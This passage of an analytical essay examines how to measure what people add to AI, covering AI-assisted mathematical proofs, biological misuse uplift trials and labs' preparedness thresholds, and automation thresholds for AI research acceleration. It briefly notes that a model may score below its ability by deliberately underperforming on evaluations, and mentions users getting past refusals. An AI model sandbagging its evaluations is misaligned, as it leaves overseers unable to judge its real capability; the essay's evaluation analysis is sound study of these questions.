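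He and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, page 522 still contained a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Conrad thought the argument was credible and had no major gaps. But about eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had found problems with help from AI models. He gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy would work. The problems were still unresolved when TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* covered the two proofs in late November.

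Masullo's 12 years and Alpöge's six weeks aren't directly comparable, because the draft isn't yet a proof, it aims to prove more, and the two men brought different knowledge to the problem. If the reported errors are real, the episode is better evidence that AI can help people check a long human argument quickly.

### Why these cases don't measure synergy

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that many mathematicians see Alpöge's proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. That may be right, but the proof alone can't establish it. Measuring what Alpöge added would require running the same version of Claude on the problem under the same conditions without him, and nobody has reported doing so.

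Claude's two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis come closest to such a comparison. Claude failed in August with little guidance and succeeded in November with Alpöge. But he may have used a stronger version of Claude and much more computing, and OpenAI published the starting point of his timeline between the two attempts. Any of these could explain the difference.

The Navier–Stokes results don't supply the missing comparison either. OpenAI spent the equivalent of $15 million on a few days of work, while Buckmaster and Alpöge spent months of their own time and an unknown amount on computing. A fair test would have to estimate the full cost of both efforts, including the mathematicians' time.

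Announcements also leave out failures. Suppose 100 mathematicians each work with an AI on a famous problem, and each team has a 1% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If only the winner announces a result, that team will look brilliant because the public won't know about the other 99. The same bias affects claims for AI alone if a company runs many attempts and publishes only the best. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches. He points out that dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs, so mathematicians also lose useful information.

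Tests on a fixed list of problems avoid this bias. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, and the model solved two, or about 3% (95% interval roughly 0.4% to 10%).

The gap between 48% and 3% is partly due to one test using problems with known answers and the other using problems nobody has solved. If nobody steered either system during its test, as is usual for a benchmark, both figures are scores for AI alone, even though Google named its system as a colleague for mathematicians. A test with a fixed computing budget also needs a rule about human help, because one good hint could help a system more than all the computing it is allowed.

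### A matched experiment

Researchers could measure the mathematician's contribution by fixing a list of problems in advance and giving every problem to each of these groups, with different people in each group:

- the model alone, with a fixed computing budget
- the model alone, with extra computing worth as much as a mathematician's time
- the model with a one-page strategy from a mathematician who gives no further help
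- the model and a mathematician working together throughout
- mathematicians with their usual tools but no AI

All groups should work at the same time, so that none can use results published later, and everyone using AI should have the same version of the model. The one-page strategy would show how much of the person's contribution comes from choosing a direction. If the strategy brings most of the benefit, a mathematician could guide many projects at once. If it brings little, the person probably helps mainly by reading partial results and changing course.

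This experiment would need to be very large if it used open problems. By the sample-size formula given earlier for chatbot tests, distinguishing a success rate of 3% from 10% takes about 190 problems per group. With 68 per group, researchers could reliably detect only a rise from 3% to about 17%. Theorems that mathematicians have proved but not yet published would be more practical, because success rates would be higher. Distinguishing 40% from 70% takes about 40 problems per group.

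Lean could grade the proofs but not the explanations. To test those, researchers could give each group's write-up to mathematicians who hadn't seen the problem and ask them to use the technique on a related one. This would be a controlled version of what reportedly happened after the unit distance result.

Teams should also record who contributed each idea. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes one simple attempt, a paper in which the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The labels show who wrote the words, but the transcripts are more useful because a mathematician's most important contribution may be a question that never appears in the paper.

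### What might remain for people

Many mathematicians think that mathematics was never only about finding proofs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions to the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought that Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

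Maynard was more hopeful, and thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly. Tao expected this understanding to take time, but noted that there was at least a human author, Alpöge, to consult. Alpöge's own grasp of the argument is incomplete, but the September result from OpenAI's agents had no human author.

Tao had said in September that he hoped AI would serve mathematicians as a microscope serves biologists. He worried that companies were using it to produce answers without the insight that often matters more. He also feared that mathematicians would stop sharing unfinished work if a company could use that work to reach the answer first. Masullo avoided AI partly because, according to Conrad, he didn't trust the systems with his ideas and thought a model might produce a proof without giving credit. If others do the same, both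 AI and human colleagues will have fewer unfinished ideas to build on.

Predictions about which jobs AI can't do in mathematics have a poor record. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Explaining may not remain a human speciality either, since AI already does much of the work on the expositions.

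A person can't delegate understanding. An AI might one day find, check and explain a proof without help, and a mathematician who only needs the theorem could then take it on trust, as a chess player copies an engine's move. But a mathematician who wants to know why the primes behave as they do would still have to work through the explanation.

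## Misuse thresholds: a person with AI against the same person without it

In most of the work described so far, a large gain from AI was good news, but companies that test their models for misuse treat it as a warning because the person using the model might be planning an attack. These companies set capability thresholds in advance to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds mostly concern uplift, meaning how much the model would add to what someone could do with other tools.

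### Whose ability, and compared with what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is a novice with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process through laboratory equipment with no person involved.

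*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to identify models that "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defined actors by their resources instead of their training. Its threshold was whether a model would help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A rich novice and a poor expert could therefore fall under different companies' thresholds.

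None of these definitions gives the amount of help as a number. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues add that the companies use different tasks, grading and reporting, so one company's uplift result can't be compared with another's.

Some misuse thresholds depend on what a model can do alone. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by attacking well-defended systems without human involvement. The commentary on the framework objects to similar wording at the High level because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

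OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. On 27 October, Help Net Security still used the April 2025 version to explain a new model's classification. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) also kept separate tests for the High and Critical biological levels.

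### Solo scores in place of trials

OpenAI defines High by what novices could do, but it relies heavily on tests of the model alone to decide whether the model has reached that level. A recent example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that the company released to approved organisations on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same learned parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions.

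On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. The two models have the same parameters, so the 15-point gap probably reflects differences in willingness to answer more than in knowledge. Because safety training may hide ability, OpenAI also calculates an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6's adjusted score was 85.0%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High. Its adjusted scores passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the model at High.

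The adjustment is a reasonable precaution because a determined user may get past refusals. But nobody has shown how a score of 80% on this test relates to the number of novices who could create a threat. OpenAI says that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity for biological harm.

The GPT-6.2 card includes a more ambitious solo test, in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of work with harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no indicative threshold yet for "what would constitute concerning uplift". The simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, so the test is more relevant to a model working alone than to a novice with a chatbot.

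### Novices answering written questions

Two trials published in 2026 measured uplift directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science degrees answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, did the coding and longer design tasks, each either with AI throughout or without it. Participants working without AI could search the internet with AI summaries switched off. Those working with AI could also use several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

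Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but their interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.5 times. If the control group is right 5% of the time, the interval corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which is still a large gain.

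Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30, so the comparison shows only that novices with AI can outscore experts who have much less time.

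The models alone often scored higher than the assisted novices. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3%, experts 32.5% and models alone 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, assisted novices scored 42.2% and models alone 60.5%. Synergy was therefore about −24 points on the first test and −18 on the second. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the loss probably came from novices rejecting or changing good answers.

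The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But this part of the study had only 18 questions, apparently with one participant answering each. If so, the novices got five right, about one more than expected at the best model's rate. A few participants had also found some of the questions online.

Using models produced no detectable gain on the long virology task, where the control group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the models' value on such tasks may come from finding the right source, and uplift depends on what the control group already has.

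### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that required physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience came in for 39 four-hour sessions. They had to complete five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instructions were the goals and safety training.

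Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The developers' safety classifiers, which block risky conversations, were turned off. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

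The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the control group finished the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after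 seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a planned one.

The evidence therefore points to a modest benefit, with considerable uncertainty. It doesn't support the claim that the models made no difference.

### Why the trials disagree

Weaker models can't explain the laboratory result, since both trials used models of about the same generation. The true effects probably differ, but chance may account for part of the gap between 4.16 and 0.79. Expressed as ratios of success, the benchmark interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 and the laboratory interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so they overlap slightly.

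Physical skill is the obvious explanation for the rest, but only a partial one. Let k be the chance that a novice gets the necessary information right, and q the chance that someone with the right information can carry out the work by hand. The novice's chance of success is k·q. Suppose q is 10%, and k is 20% with the internet and 60% with a model.

| | Information right (k) | Success (k·q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
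| Novice with the internet | 20% | 2% |
| Novice with a model | 60% | 6% |
| Novice who copies the model perfectly | 90% | 9% |

A solo score of 90% would greatly overstate this novice's chance of success with the model, which is at most 9%. But the novice is still three times as likely to succeed with the model as without it, because q cancels out of the ratio. Poor manual skill alone would make success rare in both groups without bringing the ratio down to 1.

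So k probably rose less in the laboratory than on the written tests. One reason may be that the participants could already find much of what they needed on the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a video may teach a manual technique better than text does. Another reason is that the models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. People using the models asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

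The experts who wrote the test questions had also done part of the novices' work by identifying each problem and describing it precisely. In the laboratory, participants had to notice what was going wrong and put it into words themselves. Users can fail to get much of a model's knowledge at this step, as the chatbot trials showed. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that heavier users of the models did better in cell culture.

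### Which number to act on

On the written tests, a novice trial can understate the danger. Someone who copied the model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored nearly twice as high as the average assisted novice. Some people may already use the model better than these novices did, and others could learn to. Most of the test-takers were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, while a real attacker might care much more about succeeding and practise for months.

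Trials also take so long that their results describe older models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and newer models have come out since. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A company that ran a similar trial on every new model would have to delay each release by many months or release the model before it had the results.

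These are good reasons to act on the solo score when it is higher. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues add that overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. If missing a real danger would do 50 times as much harm as adopting an unnecessary safeguard, the company should adopt an effective safeguard whenever it thinks the danger is more than about 2% likely. A trial that finds "no significant difference" is far from enough to show that the likelihood is lower than that.

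One argument for acting on measured uplift is that the thresholds concern harm people could do with a model, and a model can contain a great deal of knowledge without changing what people manage to do in a laboratory. Another is that safeguards can hinder legitimate work. GPT-6 Astra refuses nearly a third of the questions on a test that covers material legitimate biologists can use, which is presumably one reason OpenAI offers them a separate version. Finally, if every new model passes the solo test, the test no longer helps a company decide which models need more protection.

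The solo score isn't a reliable upper limit either. A team can beat it, and a model may score below its ability because it refuses or deliberately underperforms. The score also depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counts them as correct in its adjusted score, which may overstate what a model knows. Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero on the long virology task, where two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and this understates what a model knows.

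The evidence a company needs should depend on the decision it is making. Monitoring, identity checks and limits on risky answers are easy to reverse, so a company should adopt them when either the model's solo score or the team's score is worrying. It should remove them only after a trial with trained, motivated users in which the upper end of the confidence interval falls below a limit set in advance. If the model's solo score is high but uplift is low, the company should find out why, because a lack of physical skill may hold users back for years, while poor prompting could stop being a problem with the next interface.

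### What a wide interval rules out

Setting a limit in advance would also make the laboratory result easier to interpret. The upper end of its interval is 2.62, so the result is evidence against a fivefold increase among novices like these using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on which of those increases a company considers dangerous, and the thresholds don't specify this.

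Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates observed in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest increase that would matter, and suggest a fivefold increase as an example. Using the sample-size formula given earlier for chatbot tests with that higher power, the approximate numbers are:

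| Control group's success rate | Increase to detect | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.6% | Fivefold | 50 |
| 6.6% | Twofold | 530 |
| 1% | Fivefold | 470 |

The formula is rough when success is rare, but it shows why uplift trials need the most participants for the tasks closest to a real threat, which almost no novice completes. Recording intermediate steps helps, as it did in the laboratory trial, if progress on them predicts final success.

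Vaccaro, Song and colleagues prefer the uplift ratio, T/H in the notation used here. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. If 2% of unaided novices can do a task, a control group of 76 will contain no successes about 22% of the time. The ratio also doesn't show the scale of the change, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% counts as a larger uplift than a rise from 20% to 60%. A report should give both success rates as well as the ratio.

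An average can hide a few people who gain a lot. If a model did nothing for 98% of novices and made the other 2% fully capable, a group of 77 would contain one or two of the capable ones on average, and their success would look like luck. That would hardly matter for most products, but it could be the most important result of a trial involving a weapon.

Because trials are slow, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift relates to benchmark scores, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. These predictions could help decide which models to test first. But the two biology trials found very different uplift from similar models, so predictions would also have to account for the task and the users, and there are few trials to base them on.

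### A control group that already uses AI

In both trials, the control group used the internet while the researchers tried to block access to AI, which is getting harder to do. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, including AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged model use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

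Uplift looks smaller when people in the control group secretly use AI. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 18% with it, a ratio of 3.6. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 7.6% and the measured ratio falls to 2.4. Search results also contain text written by AI, and many participants will have learned to study or program with a chatbot before the trial begins, which no firewall can undo.

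*Cyborg evals* proposes letting the control group in software studies use last year's models. Misuse researchers could do this instead, but they would measure only the gain over those models. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with last year's models and 18% with the new one. AI as a whole has multiplied the internet-only success rate by 3.6, but the comparison with last year's models would show an increase of only 1.2 times.

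The smaller figure is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it does little if people can get nearly the same help elsewhere. But it is a bad basis for a threshold, because five successive models could each multiply the success rate by 1.2, raising it about 2.5 times in total, without any of them exceeding a limit of 2. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because the baseline stays fixed as models improve.

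Researchers can't fully recreate a fixed baseline from 2021. They can block AI and restrict participants to older web pages, but they can't undo several years of practice with chatbots. An uplift trial should therefore have three groups where possible: one without AI, one with the AI tools that will remain available whatever the company does, and one with the new model. The second group's tools should include models that people have already downloaded, since no company can withdraw those. They shouldn't include the company's own earlier models if the company could still restrict them, because the company could then use one risky release to justify the next.

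### Uplift for experts

OpenAI's newest models no longer differ on the question about novices. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the High biological threshold. It notes that results fell slightly on the High-level tests and improved a little on the Critical-level ones. An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability.

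The next threshold depends partly on how much a model helps experts, and trials with novices can't measure that. An expert needs less explanation and can recognise a wrong answer, so the same model might help an expert more than a novice on a hard problem but not at all on a routine one.

OpenAI asked two specialists in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

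That is mildly reassuring about novices looking for ideas. It gives little information about expert uplift, because the two specialists deliberately didn't use their expertise and nobody did the same task without the model. A better test would give two groups of experts the same harmless but equally difficult design problem, and let only one group use the model. Other experts could then grade the designs without knowing which group produced them. Even a small trial of this kind would be more relevant to the Critical threshold than a large one with novices.

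## Automation thresholds: AI with people against AI without them

Misuse thresholds concern what AI adds to people's abilities, while automation thresholds concern what AI could do without people. The natural test for automation would therefore compare a human-AI team with the same AI working alone, but most definitions of human-level AI compare AI alone with people alone.

### Beating an unaided person

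AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

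All of these definitions require A to exceed H, but they don't establish whether T still exceeds A. In the earlier example, the AI is right 85% of the time and the person 70%, but together they could reach 92%. The 90th-percentile standard also leaves out the top tenth of each profession, who may be the people directing everyone else. And an AI that outperforms a single professional may still do worse than a department.

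People also use the word AGI loosely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven or eight of ten speakers expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. Those answers are compatible if people still add something to what AI produces. But when Cotra pressed some panellists, they backed away from the definition instead of making that argument.

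### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is more precise. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A single horizon is therefore little help in judging whether a model can do work that has to be right nearly every time.

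In the first half of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long, so the measure had reached its limit before the strongest models of late 2026 appeared.

People can still contribute a lot when a model has a long time horizon. If a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks, then by the rule given earlier for programmers, someone who can instruct it and check its work in less than eight hours saves time on average. That person also catches the failures. The horizon doesn't measure how hard the failures are to catch or how much harm they would do if nobody caught them.

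We also don't know how long a horizon AI needs before it can do the work without people. The forecasters at AI Futures use the 80% horizon to predict when AI could take over an AI project's coding. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may be right, but an estimate that can change threefold because of an impression is still too uncertain to use as a threshold.

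### Removing one side

Cotra proposes asking what would happen to output if one side disappeared. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** removing all the people no longer stops output completely.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would cost more output than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

An earlier test of hers, for full automation of AI research, lies between parity and supremacy. The leading AI company passes if firing all its technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary.

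Suppose a company's output is 100 with both people and AI, 60 without the people and 30 without the AI. Then T = 100, A = 60 and H = 30.

| Milestone | Condition | In this company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | A > 0 | Passed |
| Parity | A > H | Passed: 60 against 30 |
| Cotra's full automation test | A > 0.75 × T | Not passed: the loss is 40% |
| Supremacy | A > T | Not passed |

The people here matter less than the AI, yet the company would still lose 40% of its output without them.

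The algebra also shows that parity is the old comparison of AI alone with people alone, applied to a whole organisation instead of a list of tasks. This is an improvement because an organisation has to choose its own problems and recover from its own mistakes. But parity doesn't show that people have stopped contributing; only the conditions that compare A with T do.

Cotra describes her 25% test as somewhat beyond parity. That description holds when AI already contributes a great deal. But a company that would produce 80 without its people and 90 without its AI would pass the 25% test and fail parity, because each side can nearly replace the other.

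The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. In Cotra's example, farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but machines would produce nothing without farmers. So a technology can account for most of a sector's productivity without reaching adequacy. Similarly, in the earlier formula for software releases, output falls to zero without human effort, however much code the AI writes, unless AI can also review and finish the code.

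The share of the work that people do is a poor guide to how much would be lost without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point about physical work. A robot may do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, but somebody has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%.

Cotra didn't think AI research had reached adequacy when she defined the milestones. She expected teams of agents without people to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks, but she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that AI had already passed adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that.

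### What the companies' thresholds compare

AI companies set thresholds for AI research because a model that speeds up research could help build a stronger model, which would speed up research further. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the comparison is with the same researchers in 2024, and says this level is low enough.

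OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, but there are two ways to reach it. One is to build a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in effect from 8 July) can also be met in two ways. The first is that the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, where automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

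| Threshold | Comparison | Could a company reach it with AI that can't work alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers with AI against the same researchers in 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress with AI against earlier progress without much AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical by speed | Time per model generation against 2024 | Yes, in principle |
| OpenAI, Critical by agent | AI scientist against human scientists | No |
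| Anthropic, full substitution | AI against the whole research staff | No |

Thresholds based on speed measure how much AI augments people. In the worked case, AI raises output from 30 to 100, a factor of 3.3, and it could do that even if AI working without people produced nothing. OpenAI's speed test is therefore an odd definition of full automation, although it might be hard to reach five times the old pace while people still do essential work.

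Full substitution is also ambiguous, because Anthropic's researchers already use AI. The company in the worked example passes if a model only has to match what the researchers could do without AI (60 against 30), but fails if it has to match what they do with AI (60 against 100). The stricter reading is more natural, since the model would be replacing researchers who use AI. That reading is close to supremacy but weaker, because Anthropic would accept an AI that costs several times as much as its staff.

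"Twice the rate" was also ambiguous, and after readers pointed this out, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it means twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, twice the rate would mean two such years of progress in one, a factor of 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because experiments also need computing. If progress grew with the square root of research labour and nothing else changed, twice the labour would bring about 1.4 times the progress. For the same reason, giving every researcher an assistant, as in OpenAI's High level, could fall well short of Anthropic's doubling.

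### Leading 26% of the research

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August. In the same month, the company said in a Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The 26% is based on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic gathered about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.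 More than 90% of the work reached at least the level below, "collaborates", and none was fully autonomous. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

This is consistent with a speed-up of less than two. If the percentages are shares of working time, and Claude cuts the time for the tasks it leads by 90%, cuts the time for the next 64% by a third, and leaves the last 10% unchanged, then work that took 100 hours would take about 55. That would make the staff 1.8 times as productive. Even if the tasks that Claude leads took no time, the figure would be only 1.9. If progress grows with the square root of research labour, the company's overall progress would be about 1.35 times as fast.

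The two claims can both be true, but neither confirms the other. The index describes who does the work, and Claude assigned the ratings. Claude could lead a high share of the tasks without accelerating the work if none of those tasks were bottlenecks.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, writes that OpenAI reports its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That would be 75% of working days, but it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which counts tasks by how much the AI is in charge. Neither figure shows how much of the work would still get done if the people stopped.

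### The disputed doubling

Anthropic's private version of the Risk Report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the company's central estimate of the acceleration as just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

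That review was part of an 11-week assessment in which METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

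METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. On that estimate, AI contributed a factor of about 1.7 to the 1.9-fold acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her and lists estimates that rise from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card to 1.7 in a later one and 1.9 in METR's report. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so someone who saw only public models would have underestimated the speed.

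There are several reasons to hesitate over her conclusion:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and may exaggerate the overall improvement.
- Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period without much help from AI. If an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 becomes 1.6.
- The choice of index matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's. He considers those more relevant to a feedback loop, so for this purpose the difference may be an advantage.
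- Few people can check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two, so the determination depends on who has the burden of proof. Under its policy, Anthropic makes that determination itself, and it counts a doubling that it "observes or expects", so it doesn't need to wait for certainty. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also defends the redactions and promises a company report on Anthropic's status under its policy.

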